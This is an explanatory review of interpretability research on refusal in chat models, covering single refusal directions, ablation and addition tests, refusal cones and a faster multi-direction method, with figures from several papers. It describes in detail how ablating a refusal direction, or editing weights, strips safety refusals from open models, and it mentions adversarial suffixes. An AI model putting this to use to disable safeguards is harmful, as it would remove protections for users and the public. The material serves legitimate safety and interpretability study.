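# How many dimensions refusal has in language models: single directions, refusal cones and separate harmfulness representations

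## How refusal is measured inside a language model

A chat model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to turn down harmful ones. Refusals are easy to recognise in the model's output because they tend to contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It is much harder to tell what happens inside the model before that phrase appears. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction in a model's internal activations controls whether it refuses. Researchers have since debated how many such directions exist and what they represent.

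Experiments on both sides of that argument use mostly the same method. An experimenter records the model's internal state at some point in the prompt, looks for a direction connected with refusal, changes the state along that direction, and scores what the model then writes.

### Layers, the residual stream and the chat template

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current chat models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it:

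x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)
next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

At any layer, a token's vector is the sum of its starting value and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another by writing to it and reading from it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. From here on, "activation" means the state of the residual stream at one token and one layer.

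Before a user's request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template. This fixed template places a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and begin the assistant's. Two token positions matter for refusal. The instruction token is the last token of the request, and the post-instruction token is the last token of the template, immediately before the reply.

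Attention runs only backwards, so an activation can carry information only about its own token and those before it. Activations at the last token of the request and at the post-instruction token, which ends the chat template, can therefore both carry information about the whole request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two positions differ only in whether the template's closing tokens are also available. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the post-instruction token, so most work on refusal has measured activations at or near the end of the template.

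### Concepts as directions

An activation with 4,096 numbers can be treated as an arrow from the origin to a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one. The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in this space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which the activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. The activation's projection onto a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present. To compute it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, written r · x for a direction r and an activation x. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an activation for the Matterhorn would have large projections onto the directions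 for tallness, pyramid and peak.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle on which language models represent the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is definite only once it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. They give the example of a small model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries) could tell white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. But probes trained to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's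 reached 99%, so the model did represent the board linearly, by player rather than by colour. Researchers looking for a refusal direction also have to choose how to describe that feature.

Researchers usually find a candidate refusal direction by difference-in-means. They average the model's activations at a chosen layer and token position over a set of harmful requests, then subtract the same average for harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. Dividing the resulting vector by its length gives the direction r. Averaging removes what is peculiar to single requests, such as their topic or phrasing, but keeps whatever separates the two sets as wholes. Because a well-trained model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, researchers cannot tell from this contrast alone whether the direction represents "this is harmful"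 or "I am about to refuse". Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this. They use "refusal direction" to describe the direction's function, and say it might represent harm or danger.

Sparse autoencoders can find directions without researchers having to choose a contrast first. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large collection of the model's activations. It learns a large set of features, each with its own direction in the residual stream, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then infer what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it. Lee and colleagues describe early findings that include a feature for words beginning with "w" in a small model and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model write about the bridge. Researchers have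 proposed using sparse autoencoders to find features that mediate refusal. Like difference-in-means, the method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, but it also requires the experimenter to decide which of many features to call "refusal".

Cosine similarity is the standard measure of how alike two candidate directions are. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In 4,096 dimensions, unlike in three, two directions picked at random nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between two refusal directions, an angle of about 73 degrees, is therefore far more than chance would give. Because random directions are usually almost orthogonal, near-orthogonality alone is poor evidence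 that a model represents two concepts separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that the residual streams of random pairs of tokens tend to point in similar directions, so a high cosine between two raw activations may mean very little. Subtracting one average activation from another removes most of that shared part, so cosines between difference-in-means vectors are safer to interpret.

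### Adding a direction and taking it away

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might still play no part in producing refusals. To find out, experimenters intervene.

Activation addition replaces an activation x with x + a r, where a sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues do this at every token position in a single layer, the one the direction came from. They set a to the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, which shifts the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Making a negative gives activation subtraction, which Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) also use in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.

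Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along r and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and x = (2, 1). The projection of x onto r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the component along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto r is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. Subtracting a fixed 2r gives the same answer for this x, but not in general. For x = (1, 0), the projection is 0.6, which ablation changes to 0 but subtracting 2r changes to −1.4. In practice, experimenters ablate at every layer and token position because a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

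Nobody can calculate in advance how either operation will change the model's reply. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that layers add to the stream, but what each one adds depends non-linearly on what it receives, so a vector inserted at layer 10 does not reach layer 20 unchanged. The evidence that steering works comes from experiments.

If adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests, r is sufficient for refusal, at least at that layer and strength. If ablating r makes the model answer requests it used to refuse, that is evidence that r is necessary for refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) set out this logic in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* and expect a direction that reliably mediates a behaviour to pass both tests. Either test alone can mislead. Addition may push activations to values the model never reaches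 by itself, in which case it shows what the model can be made to do but little about how it normally works. Ablation can miss a direction the model uses, because a model that uses two separate routes to refusal might still refuse after losing one. It can also stop refusals by damaging the model's general abilities, so Wang and colleagues count an intervention as successful only if the reply is also coherent.

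Random directions serve as the control. If pushing the activations equally far in a random direction changes refusals as much as pushing them along r, the effect comes from the push itself and r has no special connection with refusal. This control is easy to beat for ablation, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions usually accounts for a tiny share of any activation, so removing it should do almost nothing. The control also depends on accurate scoring. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), an automated judge gave random steering a 32.3% success rate at breaking refusals in one model, RWKV, but human raters put the rate far lower.

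### Scoring the reply

The simplest method is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I apologize" and "As an AI". For quick screening, they measure refusal without generating a reply. They add up the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that usually begin its refusals, then convert the total, P, to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). The log-odds are zero when P is 0.5 and about 2.2 when P is 0.9.

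Phrase matching can mistake helpful answers for refusals and miss real refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that starts "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and goes on to help, which phrase matching would count as a refusal. It also misses refusals with unfamiliar wording and ignores the rest of the reply. When Arditi and colleagues asked one model, under intervention, to prove that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round, so the reply contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. Another model said that it could not help, then outlined what it had declined to provide.

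For that reason they add a second score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to label replies safe or unsafe against a list of harm categories. The "safe" label covers refusals, harmless misunderstandings and gibberish, so it cannot replace a refusal score. A classifier's results also depend on its category list. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation classifier, which has no category for misinformation, missed 35 of the 48 replies that their human annotator had labelled harmful. The classifier also flagged outright refusals because they mentioned bombs.

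A judge model is a general language model with written instructions for grading replies. It handles odd phrasing better and can be instructed to check for more than the absence of a refusal. The evaluator in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), for example, measures how much useful information a reply to a forbidden request contains. But a judge's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. The first refusal judge in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) misclassified partial refusals and refusals followed by general information, and the experimenters had to rewrite its prompt. The measured success rate also depends on the cut-off score. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or higher on one judge's scale of 1 to 5, 4.6% of the replies were successes, compared with 1.3% when they counted only the top score.

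Studies disagree about how reliable automated scorers are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels, found that safety judges did little better than chance on replies to adversarial prompts. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, however, Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its errors overstated harm. The difference in samples explains at least part of this gap. The audit's annotators saw only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any scorer gets right. When Wan and colleagues ran eight scorers on the same 1,040 replies to an adversarial attack, all eight agreed on 928. But when many replies are borderline, the choice of scorer can change a result substantially. On Llama-3, refusal-direction ablation outperformed that attack by 58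 points under one scorer and 91 under another. The human annotator had not labelled the ablation replies, so it is unknown which figure is more accurate.

The suppression rate, which papers call attack success rate, is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers under an intervention. It should be compared with the rate without any intervention. Many test sets have only 100 prompts. A rate of 80% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so small differences between two directions on such a set are not reliable.

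The other rate measures over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. Over-refusal typically happens when a request only sounds dangerous, as in "how to kill the lights in my room?", an example from Zhao and colleagues. Test sets such as XSTest collect prompts of this kind. Phrase matching is better suited to this rate because it only has to detect whether the model declined. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses it for over-refusal and keeps Llama Guard 3 for harmful replies, having found that the classifier usually understated over-refusal in fine-tuned models. For a base model, which has had no chat training, phrase matching gave the lower rate, 0.4% compared with the classifier's 3.2%, probably because such a model has not learned the stock refusal phrases.

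## The 2024 finding that one direction mediates refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues previewed the result in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Arditi and colleagues then published the full paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Earlier work had shown that adding vectors to a model's activations can change its behaviour. The new finding was that one short procedure could identify, in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction that passed both the addition and ablation tests.

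The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The Qwen and Yi models learned refusal from example replies, while the Gemma and Llama models also learned it from comparisons between better and worse replies. The result therefore does not seem to depend on one style of safety training.

### Choosing one vector per model

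Arditi and colleagues took their 128 harmful training requests from three published collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and their 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each template token after the request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so there were 160 candidate vectors.

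To choose among the candidates, they used 32 further harmful requests and 32 further harmless ones, and computed three numbers for each vector:

- the average log-odds of refusal on the harmful requests when they ablate the vector;
- the average log-odds of refusal on the harmless requests when they add it;
- how much ablating it changes the model's next-token probabilities on the harmless requests, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

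They discarded every vector that, when added, did not make refusal more likely than not. They also discarded vectors with a KL divergence of 0.1 or more and all vectors from the last fifth of the layers. From the rest, they kept the vector whose ablation gave the lowest refusal score. They excluded the late layers because directions there correspond closely to particular output words, and most refusals begin with "I". Ablating the direction for "I" could lower this score by stopping the model from writing the usual refusal, without changing whatever makes it refuse.

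In Llama-3 8B, the selected vector came from layer 12 and passed both tests easily, scoring −9.7 when ablated and 7.7 when added. In Llama-3 70B, the selected vector scored only 0.13 when added, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%, so it barely met the condition for sufficiency. Some models' vectors came from about a quarter of the way through the network, and one came from more than three quarters of the way through. In nine models, the vector came from the last template token, and in both Llama-3 models it came from the marker that ends the user's turn.

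This selection step is stricter than picking the vector that best separates harmful from harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats selection by intervention as the standard that its own probe fails to meet, because the evidence for that probe is only correlational. However, the selected vector scored best among many candidates on the tests that define success. Arditi and colleagues ran their main experiments on fresh requests, so the reported effects are not an artefact of the selection, but these effects are weak evidence of how well a typical difference-in-means vector would work.

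### Removing and adding the direction

For the ablation test, Arditi and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. The share that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe fell less, from 97% to 15%, because some replies neither refused nor contained anything harmful. The other models showed the same pattern.

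The addition test used 100 Alpaca instructions, nearly all of which the models normally answer. With the vector added, the models refused them. For instance, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Ablation suppressed refusals less uniformly on a second set of harmful requests, 159 from HarmBench. Each model ran with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The suppression rate was between 78% and 84% in the three Qwen models tested, but only 23%, 7% and 4% in the three Llama-2 models. Without the system prompt, the Llama-2 rates were 80%, 61% and 63%. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful and unethical content. When Arditi and colleagues gave the same prompt to two Qwen models, the rates fell only slightly, from 79% to 76% and from 84% to 78%, so the researchers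 suspect that Llama-2 models respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general.

Ablation did little damage to the models' other abilities. On MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics), scores stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original for all but two models, Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Qwen 7B had the largest drop on the three tests, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K. If ablation had stopped the models from refusing by breaking them, they would probably have lost their ability to do arithmetic too. Anyone who has an open model's weights can make the change permanent by editing the weights.

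TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, was the exception. All 13 models did worse on it after ablation, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the ablated model gave reasons why a government might hide the truth. Arditi and colleagues note that the questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, where one would expect a model without safety training to answer differently. It is also possible, though the benchmark scores can't settle it, that the direction helps a model dispute false premises, which is not refusal in the usual sense.

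Subtracting the vector and ablating it both reduced Llama-3 8B's refusal rate to 1%, but subtraction disturbed the model more. The model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on replies it had written to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. Ablation hardly changes harmless activations because they contain little of the refusal direction, whereas subtraction shifts them by the full vector, to values the model does not normally produce.

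### Later replications and their controls

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) includes the single difference-in-means direction as a baseline on newer models. Ablating it raised the suppression rate from 1% to 65% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 20% to 80% in Qwen3 1.7B. Ablating up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rate in Qwen3 8B and 14B, but in the 1.7B model, ablating random directions raised the suppression rate from 22% to 45%. Some of the 80% in that model may therefore come from general disturbance unrelated to refusal.

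Another test is whether ablation affects tasks where the model has no opportunity to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the model had to choose a letter in a multiple-choice format, ablating the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. When the model could answer freely, ablation made it less likely to refuse the questions it had mostly refused before. We would expect these results if the direction controls refusal and does not affect the underlying knowledge.

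*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) has the most careful controls and covers eight models from four families, with up to 27 billion parameters. To find a direction, the researchers took 96 prompts and appended to each, one at a time, 24 harm-related words such as "bomb" and 24 neutral words of matching length such as "garden". They then averaged the difference in activations between the harmful and neutral versions just before the reply begins. This average is the shift that a harm word causes regardless of the prompt. They call it one dose, and they added multiples of it to the activations for prompts and words not used to compute it.

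The refusal rate rose and fell with the dose in every model. Subtracting 1.5 doses from prompts that contained an inserted harm word lowered it by 9 to 28 percentage points, and adding 1.5 doses to the original prompts raised it by 4 to 39 points. Halving the dose made both effects smaller. Random directions of the same length changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also scaled a random direction up until it disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose. It still lowered the refusal rate by 6 to 30 points less than the real direction did.

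This is good evidence that a particular direction controls refusal in a graded way, but it does not strictly repeat the 2024 experiment. Zhang and colleagues intervened at two tokens in one layer, so their smaller effects are not comparable with the near-total suppression in Llama-3 8B. That layer is also about 88% of the way through the network, in the region that Arditi and colleagues excluded as too close to the output words. In Qwen3.5-4B, the one model where Zhang and colleagues checked, the intervention also changed how often the reply delivered what the user had asked for, which partly addresses the concern that it only altered the wording.

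Matching the length of the random vectors matters at high doses. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions did not affect refusals as long as the dose was smaller than the activation, but one of them also removed some refusals when the dose was larger.

Most of the replications used small and medium-sized open models, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not extend to larger or proprietary ones. It may also hold less well for models that reason in writing before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this chain-of-thought reasoning disrupts simple steering along a refusal direction.

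### What "mediated by a single direction" claims

A direction mediates refusal if harmful requests lead to refusals through the activations' component along that direction. The paper claims that each of the 13 models has a direction that is necessary for refusal, because ablating it prevents most refusals, and sufficient, because adding it induces them. The paper also uses the term "one-dimensional subspace" for the line made up of all multiples of that direction. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, ablation leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, yet the model stops refusing most harmful requests.

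Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to extract such a direction. Their experiments do not show that every refusal depends on the direction, that the direction represents a single concept, or that no other direction would work as well, though readers have often read more than an existence proof into the title.

The 2024 tests used only requests that a model declines because they are harmful. Models also decline requests that are ambiguous or lack necessary information, that need abilities the model does not have, or that treat it as a person with a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested these cases in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Ablating the direction derived from safety refusals nearly eliminated most refusals of harmful requests, but refusal rates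 of roughly 30 to 50% remained on the other kinds, so that direction is not necessary for refusal in general. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 of their request categories suppressed refusal broadly. A single direction may therefore affect a much wider range of refusals than the 2024 direction does, if it is computed from examples that include more kinds of refusal.

### Harm, refusal or both

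Arditi and colleagues leave open whether their directions represent harm or refusal, and in their limitations section they allow that the directions may resist any straightforward interpretation. A short calculation shows why the contrast between the two sets of prompts cannot decide the matter. Suppose that an activation contains a vector a whenever the request is harmful, and a vector b whenever the model is about to refuse. If the model refuses a share p of the harmful requests and a share q of the harmless ones, the difference between the two average activations is

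a + (p − q) b

For a well-trained chat model, p is near 1 and q is near 0, so the difference-in-means vector is close to a + b. More prompts of the same kind improve the estimate of this sum but don't help separate a from b. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, which later experiments used. Any other difference between the harmful and harmless collections, such as their style, also enters the sum.

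Arditi and colleagues removed from the validation data harmful requests that the model was more likely to answer than to refuse, and harmless requests that it was more likely to refuse than to answer. This screening is sensible for testing whether an intervention changes the model's behaviour, but it removes the cases needed to distinguish harm from refusal.

The interventions also don't settle whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. If detecting harm causes a model to refuse, then adding a pure harm vector should make it refuse, just as adding a pure refusal vector would. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama-3, a direction they had built to capture harmfulness also made the model refuse harmless instructions. The effect was much weaker in Qwen2 and Llama-2, where their refusal direction was far better at producing refusals. The wording of an induced refusal is weak evidence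 too. A model trained to refuse only harmful requests might cite harm in any refusal, so Gemma's remarks about the dangers of yoga don't establish that the vector made yoga seem harmful.

Two further measurements in the 2024 paper give conflicting evidence about what the refusal direction represents. In the first, Arditi and colleagues took the direction from each of four chat models and compared it with activations in the corresponding base model, which does not refuse harmful requests. The base models' activations had a high cosine similarity with the direction on harmful requests and a low one on harmless requests. They conclude that safety training uses a representation that already exists. Since the base models were not refusing, that representation is more likely to concern harm, or something correlated with it, than refusal.

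The second measurement used an adversarial suffix, a string of text that stops a model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, such a suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The requests were as harmful as before, so here the similarity tracked refusal rather than harmfulness. But the suffix also reduced the model's attention to the request, so the model may have represented the request as less harmful. This evidence comes from one model and one suffix, which makes it weaker than the evidence from base models. Both results are compatible with a vector that partly represents harmfulness and partly represents refusal.

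### Why one working direction need not be the only one

Several directions can pass the same two tests. Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and refuses whenever the first entry of its activation exceeds 1. Harmless requests give the activation (0, 0) and harmful ones give (3, 3). The direction (1, 0) passes both tests, because ablating it turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), which prevents refusal, and adding three units of it turns (0, 0) into (3, 0), which causes refusal. The direction (0.6, 0.8) also passes both. Ablating it turns (3, 3) into (0.48, −0.36), whose first entry is below 1, and adding three units of it turns (0, 0) into (1.8, 2.4), whose first entry is above 1.

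These two directions are 53 degrees apart, and the second points mostly along an entry that doesn't affect the model's decision. Difference-in-means would return a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), which also passes. Someone who tested only one of the three could truthfully report that it was necessary and sufficient in the 2024 paper's sense.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument about addition. Adding a small vector v changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J measures how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v + v₀ has about the same effect as adding v, even though the two vectors point in different directions. The argument does not apply to ablation, because the amount that ablation removes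 depends on the activation's projection onto v + v₀ rather than v alone.

Their experiments cover five traits, such as formality and politeness, but not refusal. When they added random vectors at right angles to a steering vector in two models, the trait scores changed negligibly. This is weak support, since random vectors usually have little effect anyway. A more interesting comparison used vectors from two extraction methods, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32. The resulting trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Many different directions could work equally well, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much.

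Wollschläger and colleagues tested this directly in 2025 by searching for further refusal directions that pass both tests in the same model. They found cones of such directions.

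## Refusal cones: regions in which every direction works

A refusal cone is a set of directions built from a few basis directions. Adding any direction in the set makes the model refuse, and ablating it stops the model from refusing. Two directions that work this way form a cone only if every direction between them also works. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five basis directions in all seven chat models they tested, and concluded that no single direction governs refusal. The evidence for the cones is solid, but it isn't enough to establish that conclusion.

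### What a cone contains

Take N basis directions b₁, …, b_N, each of length one and at right angles to all the others. The cone consists of every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where each weight λᵢ is zero or positive,

apart from the zero vector. With only one basis direction, the cone is just that direction at different strengths. The right angles stop a search from filling the basis with near-copies of one direction.

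A subspace, or span, also allows negative weights. With the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane and the span is the whole plane. The vector (1, −1) is in the span but not in the cone, because its second weight is negative.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the two entries of its activation add up to more than 4. Harmless requests give (0, 0) and harmful ones give (3, 3). Adding five units along either basis direction, (1, 0) or (0, 1), raises the sum from 0 to 5, so the model refuses a harmless request. Five units along (1, 1) raise it to about 7.1. But adding any amount of (1, −1) leaves the sum at 0, because the second entry falls as much as the first rises.

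Ablation gives the same result. Ablating either basis direction from (3, 3) lowers the sum from 6 to 3, and ablating (1, 1) lowers it to 0. Every other direction in the cone gives a value between 0 and 3, so the model always answers. Ablating (1, −1), which has a negative weight, changes nothing because (3, 3) has no component along it. Wollschläger and colleagues exclude negative weights because they could make the effects of the basis directions oppose each other.

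### Finding a direction by optimisation

With difference-in-means, researchers compute a vector from average activations and test afterwards whether it controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues build the tests into the search. They start from a random direction and adjust it until it has two properties:

- Monotonic scaling: the more of the direction they add, the more likely the model is to refuse.
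- Surgical ablation: without the direction, the model answers harmful requests it used to refuse, but behaves as before on harmless ones.

They convert these properties into an error score with three parts. The first is high if the model still answers harmless requests when they add the direction, and the second is high if it still refuses harmful requests when they ablate the direction. The third penalizes side effects by measuring how much ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. The gradient of the total score gives the effect on the score of a small change to each entry of the direction. The search repeatedly adjusts the direction by a small step that lowers the score, while the model's weights stay fixed.

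Adding a direction can cause refusals even if the model can still refuse without it. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction for Llama-3 8B on the addition part alone, ablating it gave a suppression rate of only 20%, compared with more than 80% when both the addition and ablation parts had substantial weight.

The optimised directions were no better than difference-in-means directions at suppressing refusals through ablation. On JailbreakBench, both averaged about 72% across the seven Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. With activation subtraction, the optimised directions averaged 70% and the difference-in-means directions 66%.

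The optimised directions had fewer side effects. In the 2024 experiments, ablation had lowered all 13 models' scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, using the optimised direction made the drop 40% smaller on average, with reductions ranging from 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen 2.5 14B. Much of the drop therefore came from the particular vector that researchers ablated, rather than from suppressing refusals in itself. But all seven models still scored below their original level. It is unclear whether the remaining drop is avoidable, because the penalty used in the optimisation covered everyday instructions and not questions about misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA.

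Optimisation also helps when researchers want more refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues added optimised and difference-in-means directions to Gemma 2 2B at various strengths, then measured refusals of harmful requests and over-refusals on XSTest. The optimised direction gave an equal or better trade-off at every strength. Finding a usable direction also depends less on luck with optimisation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one difference-in-means candidate could both induce refusal and stay below the limit on side effects.

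The method's main weakness is that it needs example replies as training targets, and Wollschläger and colleagues generated these with the difference-in-means direction. They ablated that direction from the model to produce answers to harmful requests, and added it to produce refusals. They used the same examples for every direction they looked for, so each search favoured directions that reproduce the effects of the one already known. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. It also means that the optimised directions behave similarly partly because of the training, so this similar behaviour is poor evidence that they represent the same concept.

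### How large the cones are

To find a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues adjust all its basis directions together. At each step, they score the basis directions and a random sample of directions from the cone, then make the basis directions perpendicular again. They include the basis directions because these lie on the cone's edges, where the effect tends to fail first.

Wollschläger and colleagues then sampled 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time, which gave a distribution of suppression rates for each cone. Cones of up to five dimensions suppressed refusals in every model, but the worst samples became weaker as the dimension grew. Some directions in the larger cones hardly work, although the definition requires all of them to. When the search did not produce a basis whose directions all worked, they kept the basis whose samples performed best. The dimension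 they report for a model therefore depends on how weak a direction can be and still count as a refusal direction.

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the worst samples deteriorated faster in small models than in large ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. The number of dimensions alone can't explain the difference, because 1,536 dimensions can easily hold five vectors at right angles. Larger models may have more directions that contribute to refusal, or interventions may have fewer side effects in them.

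Refusal cones appear to have more dimensions when directions are tested by adding them than by ablating them. When added, nearly all the directions sampled from the Qwen cones induced refusals of harmless requests, even in high-dimensional cones where many of them suppressed refusals poorly when ablated.

Gemma 2 2B shows the clearest upper limit. The worst directions sampled from its cones became much less effective at five dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues also sampled several directions from each cone and counted only the most effective one for each request. The resulting suppression rate rose with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off. They conclude that the model probably does not support a five-dimensional cone. A working four-dimensional cone shows that at least four dimensions are available, but the failure at five is weaker evidence of a limit, because the optimisation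 may have missed a cone that exists.

### A cheaper way to find several directions

Cone optimisation is slow because each step runs the whole model forwards and then backwards to compute gradients. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, by Thomas Winninger, describes a method that collects the model's activations once and then works only with those. It takes seconds on a laptop, while cone optimisation takes hours.

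The method trains a small predictor f to tell activations on harmful requests from activations on harmless ones. The predictor is of a type called a kernel machine, which classifies an activation by its distance from labelled examples, so the boundary it draws between the two classes can be curved. For each activation xᵢ, the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. The method averages these gradients over n activations in a matrix, the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

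M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions along which the prediction changes most, and their eigenvalues measure how much. Only one eigenvector has a large eigenvalue if the boundary is flat, because all the gradients lie along one line, but several do if the boundary curves and the gradients point in different directions. The method then retrains the predictor with distances that give more weight to these directions, and repeats the cycle a few times. This loop is the recursive feature machine (RFM) that gives the method its name.

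Winninger compared it with the difference-in-means direction, his reimplementation of cone optimisation, and a method that groups harmful requests by topic and computes one difference-in-means vector per group. The table gives suppression rates on HarmBench in per cent, with the number of directions ablated together in brackets.

| Model | No intervention | Difference-in-means (1) | Cone optimisation (5) | Topic groups (5) | RFM-AGOP (1) | RFM-AGOP (5) |
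|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 72 | 74 | 77 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 73 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 56 | 91 | 52 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 34 | 37 | 20 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | not run | 12 | 6 | 19 |

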